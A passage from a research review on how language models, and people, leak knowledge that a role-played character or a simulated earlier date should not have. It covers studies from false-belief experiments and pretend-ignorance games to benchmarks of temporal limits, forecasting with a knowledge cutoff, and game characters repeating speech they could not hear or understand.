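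Students who knew that the violin was in the red container put the chance that Vicki would look there at 34 per cent, against 23 per cent for those who didn't know where it was. Knowing that it was in the purple container had no significant effect. Birch and Bloom concluded that knowing an object's location biases adults when Vicki might plausibly look there. The red container was plausible because it stood where she had left the violin.

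By the criterion above, the comparison between red and purple is cleaner, because both groups knew where the violin was and only the place differed. The students who read "another container" had less information. The gap between red and purple was 15 points.

Later studies found much smaller effects. In *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) ran seven versions of the experiment with a total of 3,074 people. They measured effects by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Between people told the violin was in the red container and people told only that it was in "another container", d was 0.20, compared with 0.47 in the original study. Between people told it was in the red container and people told it was in the purple one, d was 0.24, compared with 0.65. In their largest experiment, which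 also varied the order of the containers, people who knew the violin was in the red container gave that container a probability of 22 per cent, while people who knew it was in the purple one gave the red container 16 per cent.

Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt calculate that a study would need 394 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.20. Birch and Bloom had about 50. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt also doubt that the task measures only what it is supposed to, because a bias towards the violin's true location can't explain a result from one of their own experiments. People who knew that the violin was in the purple container gave the *red* one a 31 per cent chance, while people who didn't know where it was gave the red one 22 per cent.

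Abutto (2023), in *Replication of study 'The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs'*, tested 374 people and got 24.0 per cent against 20.5 for the red container, not a significant difference. Abutto then combined this result with the original and two earlier replications, which gave a difference of about 5 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.4 to 8.5. This estimate is rough because Abutto had to reconstruct one replication's figures from incomplete information.

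The bias is probably real, but in this task it moves adults' estimates by only a few points, and it may not reflect a general inability to set knowledge aside. *Hindsight Bias and False-Belief Reasoning From Preschool to Old Age* (2021) compared errors about other people's false beliefs with hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate, after learning an outcome, how well one would have predicted it. Both errors appeared consistently across the lifespan, but they did not correlate, so someone who avoids one well may still be prone to the other.

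### Pretending not to know

Estimating where Vicki will look is different from playing Vicki. Mazor, Firestone and Phillips (2026) came closer to role play in *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, in which 1,001 adults played a game while pretending not to know the answer. About half played Battleship, which involves finding three ships hidden in a grid of 25 squares, and the others played Hangman, which involves guessing a word letter by letter. Each person played five normal games and five with the solution on the screen throughout, when they earned a bonus for playing as they would have without it. They only had to pretend to be themselves without one piece of information, which is surely easier than playing a Roman.

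The players were good at pretending not to know. Twenty of the Battleship players found every ship without a miss when they were supposed to be pretending, and the researchers excluded them. The rest took 16.1 guesses on average when pretending and 15.9 when playing normally. Hangman players made slightly too many wrong guesses when pretending, 2.8 compared with 1.9 in normal play, but the words that drew more wrong guesses in normal play also drew more when they pretended (a correlation of 0.97).

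Even the pretenders' wrong guesses made sense. A Battleship player who has just hit both squares of a small boat can't tell whether it is part of the three-square submarine, and may try the next square to check. Normal players did this 52 per cent of the time if they had not yet found the submarine and 4 per cent if they had. Pretenders, who could see that there was nothing to check, did it 22 per cent and 4 per cent of the time, respectively. They also reproduced patterns in normal players' timing, such as slowing down after a hit.

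Pretenders overacted in some ways. In Battleship, normal players were about 0.1 seconds faster on hits than on misses, while pretenders were about 0.3 seconds faster. Pretenders in Hangman did not exaggerate this difference. Pretenders' games were also too similar. Their number of misses varied much less from game to game (in Battleship, the standard deviation was 1.6, against 2.6 for normal players), because they rarely gave themselves a very lucky or unlucky game. In Hangman, they tended to open with the same letter whatever the word's category and length.

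Mazor and colleagues argue that people did this by simulating ignorance, using a simplified picture of their own thinking, rather than by suppressing what they knew. If they had suppressed the solution imperfectly, the solution should have pulled their guesses in different directions in different games, making the games more varied. Few players mentioned suppression when asked how they had done it, and excluding those players did not change the main results. The researchers concede that they can't fully rule out suppression.

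In one part of the experiment, people failed the criterion badly. Players continued a half-finished game of Hangman in which the word was a fruit and the board showed _A_A_A. Of those playing normally, 90 per cent guessed B or N next, presumably because they thought of "banana". Among pretenders, 78 per cent of those who knew the word was BANANA did so, compared with only 29 per cent of those who knew it was PAPAYA. Both groups of pretenders saw the same board, so the hidden word alone made the 49-point difference.

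Many of the PAPAYA group avoided P because they realised it would look suspicious, but they chose letters that are in neither "papaya" nor "banana". They apparently couldn't tell that "banana" would have come to mind at once if they had not seen the answer. The same happened with a body part that began with HA. Among pretenders who knew the word was HAND, 79 per cent guessed a letter that fitted HAND, against 39 per cent of those who knew it was HAIR. Mazor and colleagues suggest that people can observe themselves choosing between possibilities but not how the possibilities occur to them. They also suggest that a word may be harder to suppress than the positions of ships on a grid.

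Other players who watched replays could not tell which games were pretend. They were right 51 per cent of the time in both Battleship and Hangman, about the same as the 50 per cent expected by chance. A simple statistical classifier that used only three features of each game, including the typical time per guess, was right 72 per cent of the time for Battleship and 60 per cent for Hangman. People who judge a model's role play by how convincing it seems may miss leaks in the same way, which is a good reason to compare the model's replies across versions of a scene instead.

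## Facts from training that the character could not know

A tester can easily change a fact in a story, such as where a letter is hidden, but can't easily change what a model learned in training. Most tests for leaks from training therefore ask a character something it could not know and count how often the model answers anyway. This works best when the answer is hard to guess. If Harry Potter, in his fifth year at school, mentions his wife Ginny Weasley, the name almost certainly comes from the model's knowledge of the later books.

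### Characters fixed at one point in a story

Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *TIMECHARA*, use this example to introduce a test of characters who live at a stated moment in a story. They generated 10,895 interview questions for 14 characters from *Harry Potter*, *The Lord of the Rings*, *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*. There are five types:

- Future: an interviewer asks first-year Harry who his wife is.
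- Past-absence: an interviewer asks Hermione whether she saw Harry receive the Invisibility Cloak at Christmas. She was not there.
- Past-presence: Ron, who was there, gets the same question.
- Past-only: second-year Harry has to say who Dobby is, which doesn't depend on his having attended a particular event.
- Fake-based: the question contains an error that the character should correct, as when an interviewer asks Harry, a Gryffindor, how he became a Slytherin.

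Ahn and colleagues told each model the character's place in the story and instructed it not to mention anything later. On a sample of 600 questions, GPT-4o, then a leading model, gave acceptable answers to 90 per cent of the past-presence questions but only 46 per cent of the future ones. Worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and self-correction didn't help much, and none of the standard methods tested got any model above 51 per cent on future questions. When GPT-4 Turbo was given a search of the novels that could return passages from later in the story, its score fell from 46.5 to 33.5 per cent.

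Some of these failures may come from the wording of the questions rather than from training. Half of the questions about future events in the sample came from templates that describe the event, such as one asking first-year Harry how he felt when he and Ron took the enchanted car to Hogwarts. A model can accept that premise and answer using only what the question says. Forecasting tests have a related problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that people who choose questions about the past already know what happened, and their choice can give away the outcome.

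Ahn and colleagues then split the task. The same model first located the event in the books and decided whether it lay in the character's future. If it did, they added a reminder to the prompt. GPT-4o's score on future questions rose from 46 to 94.5 per cent, so it could usually tell that an event lay in the future but often failed to act on this when just asked to reply in character. The method also made it suppress knowledge the character should have had, and its score on past-presence questions fell from 90 to 83 per cent.

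The model that judged the replies also scored the more careful characters slightly lower for personality (6.02 out of 7, against 6.26). Ahn and colleagues think it favoured characters who disclosed information indiscriminately. A developer who used these scores to choose between systems could pick the one that leaks more.

### Dead people and later presidents

Real people have a clearer limit, because nobody learns anything after they die. *Concept Incongruence* (Bai, Peng et al., 2025) had models play 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993. It asked them about American presidents, either by number ("Who was the 41st U.S. president?") or by year, from 30 years before the figure's death to 30 years after it. The models answered every question correctly when they weren't playing anyone.

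Bai and colleagues expected a character to answer questions about events before their death and abstain on questions about later events. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, abstained on 18.7 per cent of the questions about later events, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet abstained on 9.6 per cent. Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4.1-nano almost never abstained.

In some replies, the model abstained but still gave an answer. Asked about the 46th president, a model playing Marie Curie said that it didn't know and then added, "Let me ask my husband. Oh, he told me it's Joe Biden." Llama gave an answer in about 60 per cent of the replies in which it abstained. A scorer who only looked for "I don't know" would count these as successes, so Bai and colleagues measured abstentions and answers separately.

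Claude's abstentions rose gradually over the years around the character's death, and Llama's showed a weaker version of the same pattern. If a model had placed the limit at the wrong date, its abstentions would have jumped at that date. Bai and colleagues conclude that the models have no clear representation of the year of death. They also looked for one inside Llama with linear probes.

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. It multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and gives one label if the total is above a threshold and another if it is below. Bai and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a person was dead or alive. If a probe gets this right for people outside its training set, the activations contain the information in an easily readable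 form.

The probes were right nearly 100 per cent of the time when the prompt was "Tell me something about" a person, but their accuracy levelled off at about 85 per cent when the prompt was "You are" that person. Other probes predicted whether the person was alive in a particular year. They were less accurate for years closer to the person's death, both in role play and outside it, which fits the gradual change in the replies.

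The probe results probably explain only a minority of Llama's failures to abstain. Llama abstained on under a fifth of the questions it should have refused, although a probe was about 85 per cent accurate at detecting whether the person was alive or dead. A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. The drop in probe accuracy from 100 to 85 per cent may be partly due to the prompt, since "You are Marie Curie" describes someone who is about to speak, and a model could reasonably represent her as alive.

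Role play also made the models less accurate about facts the character could know. When Llama didn't abstain, its accuracy fell from 100 to 92 per cent, and accuracy fell by similar amounts for Gemma and GPT-4.1-nano. Accuracy fell even when the models played living public figures. On yes-or-no questions about when works of art came out, Llama's accuracy fell from 85.0 to 38.6 per cent. Bai and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the year of a presidency from Llama's activations, and the probe's typical error grew from 2.6 to 10.8 years in role play.

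### Whether Marilyn Monroe may discuss later politics

A user might want to hear what Marilyn Monroe, who died in 1962, would make of politics today. For that user, it isn't wrong for the model to answer, and repeated reminders that she died in 1962 would be a nuisance. Bai and colleagues accept this, and they regard the request as underspecified and the desirable behaviour as an open question.

In their basic prompt, Bai and colleagues told the model only to play the role and output the answer. They did not specify what the character should know or at what age the model should play them, so the low abstention rates mostly show what these models do by default. When they gave the year of death and told the model to compare it with the year of the event, Llama's abstention rate on events after the death rose by 75.5 percentage points, to about 94 per cent, and Gemma's rose by 66.1 points.

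The objection doesn't excuse every failure. Someone who wants a well-informed Monroe is badly served by a model that gets more presidents wrong when it plays her. Nor does the objection justify a Marie Curie who says she doesn't know the answer and then gives it. The stricter prompt also lowered accuracy by a further 6.5 points for Llama and 8.1 for Gemma. The objection doesn't apply to the Harry Potter results, because that prompt explicitly ruled out later facts.

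### Recognising a limit and keeping to it

GPT-4o could often tell that an event lay in Harry's future but still talked about it. Han and colleagues built *CHARM* to measure this kind of failure directly. Its characters come from five cultural regions and range from Confucius to Sherlock Holmes. The tests use the historical characters and set two kinds of limit. A temporal limit rules out knowledge of modern things such as smartphones. A cross-universe limit rules out knowledge of people from outside the character's world, such as when Shakespeare is asked about Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in the television drama *The Queen's Gambit*.

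Each test has two parts, which Han and colleagues ran separately. The awareness question is "Do you know Beth Harmon?", and Shakespeare should answer "No". The compliance question is "Who taught Beth Harmon how to play chess?", with five options, one of which is "I cannot answer that question." Shakespeare should choose that one. Pairing the two results gives four cells:

| | Chooses "I cannot answer" | Chooses another option |
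|---|---|---|
| Says he does not know her | Consistent | Compliance gap |
| Says he knows her | Incidental refusal | Recognition failure |

GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026, answered 86.9 per cent of the awareness questions correctly but only 45.2 per cent of the compliance questions. It failed to abstain in the other 54.8 per cent of cases. The compliance gap, where it had answered the matching awareness question correctly, accounted for 50.3 per cent of all cases, and recognition failures accounted for the remaining 4.5 per cent. Han and colleagues count the gap pair by pair, which is why it is larger than the difference between 86.9 and 45.2. The compliance gap was larger than the rate of recognition failure for all six models they tested. Gemini 3.5 Flash did best on compliance, with 64.4 per cent.

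For the cross-universe questions, Han and colleagues also checked whether the model was drawing on its own knowledge. They call a case a verified parametric override if it meets three conditions:

1. The model, as Shakespeare, says that he does not know Beth Harmon.
2. Still as Shakespeare, it picks the true answer to the question about her teacher, who was Mr Shaibel, the custodian of her orphanage.
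3. As Beth Harmon, it gives the same true answer when asked who taught her.

GPT-5.5 met the first two conditions in 519 cases and all three in 510 of them, or 98.3 per cent. The third condition rules out lucky guesses and shows that the model wasn't declining every question in the format.

Overrides account for much less of GPT-4o's behaviour. It fell into the compliance gap on 78 per cent of the cross-universe questions, about 570 cases, but chose the true answer in only 60 of them. Picking at random among the four substantive options would have produced the true answer about a quarter of the time. When asked who taught Beth Harmon, GPT-4o's Shakespeare should have said that he couldn't answer, but he usually gave a false answer rather than revealing the true one.

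GPT-5.5's compliance gap was 87.8 per cent on the cross-universe questions and 4.5 per cent on the temporal ones. Han and colleagues suggest that facts about particular people are harder to suppress than general modern concepts. The wording of the questions may also have contributed. A typical temporal question is about what "you" do when your smartphone battery dies, which makes no sense to Shakespeare. The question about Beth Harmon reads like a quiz, and the prompt included instructions to "select the correct answer" and to select the one the character would most likely give. A model that prioritised the first instruction would pick Mr Shaibel.

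The cross-universe totals also overstate the number of independent tests. There were 732 compliance questions but only 80 awareness questions, so each "No" about someone like Beth Harmon counts in about nine pairs.

### Does the model recognise the limit when it answers?

Han and colleagues describe the models as breaking limits that they recognise. But the "No" to the awareness question and the answer about Mr Shaibel to the compliance question come from separate runs. Only the awareness question raises the issue of whether Shakespeare could know Beth Harmon. The compliance question presupposes that she exists, and nothing in that run shows that the model considered the issue.

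Han and colleagues also asked GPT-4o both questions in the same conversation, with the awareness question first. Its compliance on cross-universe questions rose from 10.4 to 80.6 per cent. They note that answering "No" may have led the model to apply the limit, or the model may only have been staying consistent with its previous answer. They therefore treat the result from separate runs as a conservative lower bound on how well the model can comply.

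The separate runs weaken the claim. They show that a model can identify the limit when asked about it and often exceeds it otherwise. They don't show that the model had worked out the limit when it failed to hold back the fact. "Override" suggests that the role and the fact compete, but a model that never worked out what Shakespeare could know would produce the same numbers. Zhang cites a similar gap in theory-of-mind tests, in which models answer questions about a character's mental state but don't apply the answers.

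Researchers could separate these explanations fairly easily. The compliance prompt asked for brief reasoning before the answer, so they could count how often that reasoning mentions what Shakespeare could know. They could also first ask whether he knows of someone other than Beth Harmon whom he has never heard of. If compliance still rose, the reason could not be consistency with an earlier "No" about Harmon.

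Under either explanation, it helps developers to have the model work out what the character knows before it replies. Filtering the character's memory, another common remedy, can't remove facts from the model's weights.

### Telling a model that it is an earlier year

A prompt can set a limit on knowledge without assigning a character. Researchers tell a model to behave as if its training had ended on an earlier date, usually to test its forecasts on events that have already happened. This is a useful comparison for role play because the instruction is unambiguous about what the model should ignore.

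*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) instructed three models from 2024 to answer three kinds of question as if it were an earlier date. It counted a success when the instruction moved the answer towards what someone at that date would have said. The instruction worked about 82.5 per cent of the time on plain facts, such as who is president, and about 70 per cent of the time on words whose meaning has changed. For example, a model told that it is 2010 should define "TikTok" as the sound of a clock.

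The third kind involved consequences of events after the cutoff, and the success rate was only 19.2 per cent. With a cutoff in 2018, the model had to predict the year of the Tokyo Olympics. The right answer is 2020, because nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay the Games to 2021. A model can leak that knowledge by answering "2021", even if it doesn't mention the pandemic. A character could leak in the same way, by correctly predicting how long a war will last without mentioning any of its events.

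Models trained to reason at length did much better on these questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 70 per cent, compared with 14 to 20 per cent for GPT-4o, depending on the prompt. But telling an ordinary model to reason step by step can lower its success rate. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* that this instruction cut GPT-4o's success rate on such questions from 56.7 to 28.6 per cent. They suspect that the reasoning brings up facts from after the cutoff.

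Having the model restate its cutoff in one short sentence before answering raised GPT-4o's rate to 77.2 per cent. This resembles first asking Shakespeare whether he knows Beth Harmon. But the absolute numbers depend heavily on the test. With the same basic instruction, GPT-4o had succeeded on only 14 per cent of these questions in the earlier work. Asai and colleagues kept only the questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff, which may explain part of the difference.

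They also asked Llama-3.3-70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event. With the basic instruction, accuracy rose from 67 per cent when the cutoff was the year of the event to 75 per cent when it was nine years earlier. Average accuracy rose from 72 to 89.5 per cent when the model restated its cutoff and then recalled a relevant fact with its date. The right answer under a cutoff was always "No", so this test could not detect whether the model also denied events it should have known about.

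The wording and position of the limit also matter. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026), models leaked more when told "Assume today is May 1, 2009" than when told "Use only information available before May 1, 2009", though both set the same limit. They also leaked more when the limit came after the question than before it. Most role-play prompts resemble the first wording because they imply a limit on knowledge without stating one, as in "You are William Shakespeare".

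Ding and colleagues also tested newer models on questions about particular events, and these were their leakage rates, in per cent:

| Model | Cutoff 1 day before the event | 14 days before | 30 days before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.6 | 13.1 | 7.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.0 | 11.5 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 41.8 | 40.5 |

Ding and colleagues count every correct prediction as a leak, but a well-informed person can often predict an event's outcome the day before, so some of the correct answers in the first column may be forecasts rather than leaks. Forecasts should get less accurate as the event gets further away. Accuracy fell in this way for GPT-5.4 and Claude but hardly changed for Gemini, which makes a leak much more likely in Gemini's case.

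The same measure makes their most impressive result harder to interpret. Ding and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to criticise answers that used later facts, and its average leakage on these questions fell from 76.75 to 0.75 per cent. Someone who didn't know the outcomes but tried to predict them would be right more than 0.75 per cent of the time, unless the questions were extremely hard. The trained model may therefore mostly be declining to predict, which their definition of the task allows. That would be over-suppression for a character who ought to have opinions about the future.

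### Forecasts of things that have already happened

Forecasting is a more sensitive test for leaks, because knowing the outcome can shift the probability a model gives without appearing in its text. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 questions from a forecasting site and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Some of the events happened before any model's training ended, so the models had probably seen the outcomes, but the rest happened after every model's training had ended, so no model could have seen them.

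Each forecast's Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50 per cent gives 0.25. If the instruction worked perfectly, the scores for the two groups of questions should be about the same. It closed 48 per cent of the gap between them overall, but 91 per cent for business questions and only 33 per cent for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the training text covered elections and wars so heavily.

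This was rarely visible in the models' written reasoning. When Li and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, 98.8 per cent of the explanations from models trained to reason mentioned nothing from after the cutoff. Yet those models had a larger remaining gap than the others, 0.097 against 0.067.

Even a small leak improves a forecast's score a lot. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) model a leak as moving the honest forecast a fraction w of the way to the actual outcome. This multiplies the error by (1 − w) and the Brier score, which is the squared error, by (1 − w)². For example, an honest forecast of 40 per cent for an event that happens scores 0.36. If a leak moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70 per cent, the score falls to 0.09. That is three quarters of the improvement a full leak would give, and a forecast of 70 per cent doesn't look suspicious.

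The gap that Li and colleagues found has another possible cause. The events the models had learned about happened less than a year and a half after January 2023, while the others happened at least two years after it. The later events would be harder to predict even for a model that followed the instruction perfectly. Human forecasters did about equally well on both groups, but they made their forecasts soon after each question opened, so they didn't have to predict as far ahead.

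The timing is better evidence. GPT-5.1's forecasts got sharply worse for events after its training data ended in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's got sharply worse for events after its training data ended in January 2025. A gradual increase in difficulty would not make each model's forecasts suddenly get worse at a different date.

Zhang and Stadie show that a simple comparison of scores on earlier and later events can easily mislead. They tested five leading models only on events that took place after training had ended, so no outcome could have been in the training data. Four of the models still did better on the earlier events, which looks like a leak. They did so because a model has more information about the months just before its training ended, and that background helps it predict what comes next. Using this background is legitimate in a test of forecasting skill, but it would be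 a leak in a model that is supposed to be speaking in January 2023, since nothing from 2024 should influence its answer.

Zhang and Stadie found a significant jump at the end of training for GPT-5.5, but not for DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6 or GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5's advantage over forecasts that related models had made before the outcomes were known dropped by 0.078 in December 2025, when its training data ended. For the other three models, the tests could have missed leaks smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11 on the Brier scale. The jumps that Li and colleagues report, of roughly 0.13 and 0.17, are above that range. The two groups used different models and questions, so it is unclear how common large leaks are in newer systems.

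## Facts in the prompt that the character could not perceive

A game character who knows no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. When a companion asks what the mechanics said, the character replies that they were talking about a mirror in the warehouse.

In this example from Zhang, Gemma-4-31B played the character. It could not have learned about this mirror in training, but the Spanish sentence was in its prompt and it can read Spanish. When Zhang changed the object and the place, the reply changed with them. Zhang tested 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and ran the main tests on six proprietary models and one much larger open-weight model.

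Leaks like this happen only if developers put facts in the prompt that the character doesn't know. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) reviews 42 papers on game characters that run on language models. The most common design, used in 24 of the papers, puts the persona, the recent conversation, the state of the game world and some rules in a single prompt. Most papers gave the model only part of the world's state, such as a summary of what is near the character. Such a summary could easily include nearby speech that the character can't follow. But most designs don't pass one character's conversations to another, so Zhang's scenes are closest to games and simulations in which several characters talk in the same place.

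### Net use

Zhang wrote 480 scenes, each with a counterfactual twin that has a different hidden object and place. The main measure, net use, is the percentage of replies that name the object or place from their own version of the scene, minus the percentage that name either of those from the other version.

Suppose a tester collects ten replies to each version:

| Version | Names its own object or place | Names the other version's | Names neither |
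|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror in the warehouse | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Glove in the basement | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Of the 20 replies, 12 (60 per cent) name something from their own version and 4 (20 per cent) name something from the other version, so net use is 40 percentage points. The subtraction removes lucky guesses. If the character suggested the warehouse in all 20 replies, ten would match their own version and ten the other, so net use would be zero.

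A program scored the replies using a fixed list of 12 objects and 12 places with their synonyms. Human readers agreed with the program in 773 of 782 cases about whether the reply used the hidden fact.

Net use detects a fact only if the reply names it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, no story contained the secret word. Even so, a second model that saw two stories picked the one written with a given secret up to 79 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. For example, a story written with the secret "violin" described a slender stringed instrument. So a net use of zero doesn't show that the hidden fact had no effect on the reply.

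To detect over-suppression, Zhang included controls in which the character could follow the same speech, because they were fluent in the language, had a working translator or were within earshot. Permitted use is the percentage of replies in these controls that name the fact.

Zhang also asked each model two kinds of question outside the role play. The translation probe checked whether the model itself understood the foreign sentence. In the state probe, the model read the character description and the scene, then judged whether the character could hear and understand what was said. A model that fails the state probe may leak because it has misread the scene.

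### Speech the character could not understand or hear

The first 288 scenes use three characters from a role-playing game. The prompt contains a character sheet and a description of the scene in JSON, a text format made of labelled fields. Someone speaks either in a language that isn't on the character's list (Chinese, Japanese or Spanish) or in English that a field marks as inaudible. A companion who missed the speech then asks about it.

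Across the 11 open-weight models, net use was 66.7 points for speech the character could not understand and 72.2 points for speech the character could not hear. Every model scored at least 45 points on both. When asked about a conversation its character could not hear, Gemma-4-31B replied, "Some drunken rambling about losing a glove in a sewer." When Zhang replaced the speech with noise, only 0.3 per cent of replies named the hidden fact.

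Naming either the object or the place counts as a use, which is a fairly loose standard. Under a stricter standard that required both, net use was still 47.8 and 54.5 points. Net use also varied with the companion's question. It was 81.7 points when the companion asked what was said, but still 52.7 when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it and 50.1 when the companion asked what to do next.

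The language leaks decreased but persisted when the prompt stated directly that the character didn't understand the language, so that the model no longer had to infer this from a list. When Zhang added a field stating this, net use fell by only 21.6 points. A sentence saying that the character did not speak the language lowered it by 32.7 points, but six models still scored between 39 and 69.

Most models identified the character's limit correctly. Ten of the 11 answered the state probe about language correctly in at least 87 per cent of scenes. Net use in the scenes with correct answers was 68.4 points, slightly above the overall figure. Nine models did as well on the probe about hearing, but Phi-4 was right in only 34 per cent of scenes and Nemotron-3-Nano in 54 per cent, so misidentifying the limit explains part of these two models' leaks.

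As with Shakespeare and Beth Harmon, the correct answer and the leak usually come from separate runs, so the model may not have considered the limit when it spoke as the character. But sometimes both appear in the same reply. One character says two people are talking about an envelope, complains of not understanding a word, and adds, "Something about the parking lot, though."

The figures of 66.7 and 72.2 don't show which limit is harder to keep, because the prompts presented the two limits differently. When Zhang used the same kind of field for both, characters leaked unheard speech 27.1 points more than information covered by the other limit. When the character's inability to hear was in the scene description instead, unheard speech leaked less than the other information.

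Within the Qwen3.5 family, net use of facts the character could not perceive rose from 13.9 points at 0.8 billion parameters to 82.7 at 9 billion. The smallest models may score lower because they make less use of anything in the prompt.

Zhang also tried instructing the model in the system prompt (the general instructions that precede a scene) to preserve the character's knowledge limits. This roughly halved net use for Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, to about 23 points each, but left Qwen3.5-9B at 85.

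### Hidden actions, private messages and searches

Another 192 scenes contain only one event each, with a field that records whether the character has access to it. In one, a character named Mira Sen cannot hear Alex say that the glove is in the church. Qwen3.5-9B has her say that she heard Alex mention it, "though he wasn't speaking to me directly," inventing a way for her to know that the scene rules out. In the twin scene, she makes almost the same excuse about a broom in the stairwell.

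The companion had asked, "What information did you get about the item and its location?" This assumes that Mira got some, which may encourage leaks. But the wording can't be the whole cause, because when Zhang took Alex's sentence out of the prompt, the same model answered the same question properly, with Mira saying that she had not received the latest findings.

In 96 of these scenes, which Zhang set aside to confirm the earlier results, the 11 models had an average net use of 74.7 points for unheard speech, 35.6 for speech in a language the character did not know, 60.6 for actions the character could not see and 72.0 for private messages to someone else. The models differed widely. Mistral-Small-24B, for example, almost never used what was said in the unknown language but repeated unheard speech and private messages in most replies.

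Four of the models also had to choose one of two places for the character to search. Moving the hidden object from place B to place A made the character 49 to 63 points more likely to search A, depending on why the character lacked the information. After four exchanges about other things, net use was still between 51 and 71 points.

### Proprietary models

Zhang ran the proprietary models on the game scenes, always with the question about what was said. On this question the 11 open-weight models averaged 82 points for speech the character could not understand and 87 for speech the character could not hear. The table gives net use in points, with permitted use in per cent in the last column:

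| Model | Language list only | Field: not understood | Sentence about the language | Field: not audible | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 99.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 5.4 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 99.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 99.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 35.8 | 21.7 | 8.0 | 99.0 |
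| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open-weight) | 71.2 | 43.4 | 21.2 | 78.3 | 93.8 |

Five of the six proprietary models stayed at or below 9 points throughout without withholding what the character could say. A language model can therefore keep a fact in its prompt out of a character's dialogue, at least in scenes like these. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro is large and leaked about as much as the small models.

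Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception, although it answered the state probe correctly in 96.5 per cent of scenes. Oddly, it leaked more when a field stated that the character had not understood. These results come from the lowest reasoning setting. At high reasoning effort, its net use with only the language list fell from 26.0 to 3.0 points, and its permitted use for fluent characters stayed at 100 per cent.

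### Small changes of format

Gemma-4-31B leaked unheard speech at 51 points in the game scenes but at no more than 4 in the first set of minimal scenes, although the limit was the same. To find out why, Zhang replaced one part of the minimal prompts at a time with the matching part from the game scenes. Changing only the layout of the scene data raised Gemma's net use from 0 to 62 points. The layout had no such effect on Qwen3.8-27B, but changing only the character sheet raised its net use from 9 to 68 points.

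Zhang repeated this on 96 new scenes. These are the results for the four models that leaked least at the start, in points:

| Model | Minimal prompt | System prompt changed | Character sheet changed | Layout changed | Question changed | All four changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96 | 8 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 | 10 | 72 | 12 | 0 | 71 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 25 | 21 | 78 | 98 | 98 | 100 |
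| Seed-OSS-36B | 57 | 54 | 74 | 73 | 98 | 90 |

A developer who tested Gemma only on the minimal prompts would have concluded that its characters don't reveal what they couldn't hear. Rearranging the data fields could then make a character repeat nearly all of it.

Zhang also worked in the other direction, starting from the game prompts. Gemma still leaked at 50 points after Zhang changed the question, added a field naming the type of limit, and removed the character sheet and scene description. These changes kept the layout of the game scenes, so the result fits the earlier one.

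Most proprietary models were more robust. With all four parts changed, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13, while the other four stayed at or below 1. The results for those four are encouraging, but Zhang tried only two formats and a few mixtures of them. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) compared how well models follow instructions in prose, tables and other formats, and found no format that was best everywhere. The best format for one model could be the worst for another, so developers can't just look up a safe layout.

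### Writing as the author, and thinking first

A model playing a character might leak because it is continuing the scene as someone who can see all of it. If so, asking it to write the character's line as the scene's author should make little difference. Zhang tried this on the open-weight models and got 76 points for speech the character could not understand and 81 for speech the character could not hear, both about 6 points lower than in role play.

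When the models wrote as narrators describing the scene, they stated the hidden content even more often, at 95 and 97 points. A narrator can do this because, as Genette pointed out, the one who speaks need not be the one who perceives. Stating the content is harder to justify when the models write as authors, because the line still belongs to a character who didn't understand or hear it.

Across seven open-weight models, reasoning before replying lowered leaks of unheard speech by 8.5 points but made no clear difference to leaks of speech in an unknown language. Nearly all of the improvement came from Qwen3.8-27B, whose leaks of unheard speech fell from 73 to 18 points. GLM-4.7-Flash's leaks of speech in an unknown language rose from 63 to 89 points. In one case, it wrote in its reasoning that two people were gossiping "in a language he doesn't understand", then said in its reply where the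 wallet was.

Reasoning can help a lot, as it did for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but how much it helps depends on the model. *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (Feng, Dou and Kong) reached a similar conclusion about role play in general after testing 24 models on six benchmarks.

### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to add a rule to the prompt. When Zhang told the models that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand, net use fell by about 20 points, but permitted use also fell by 9, so the rule made characters somewhat more reticent about everything.

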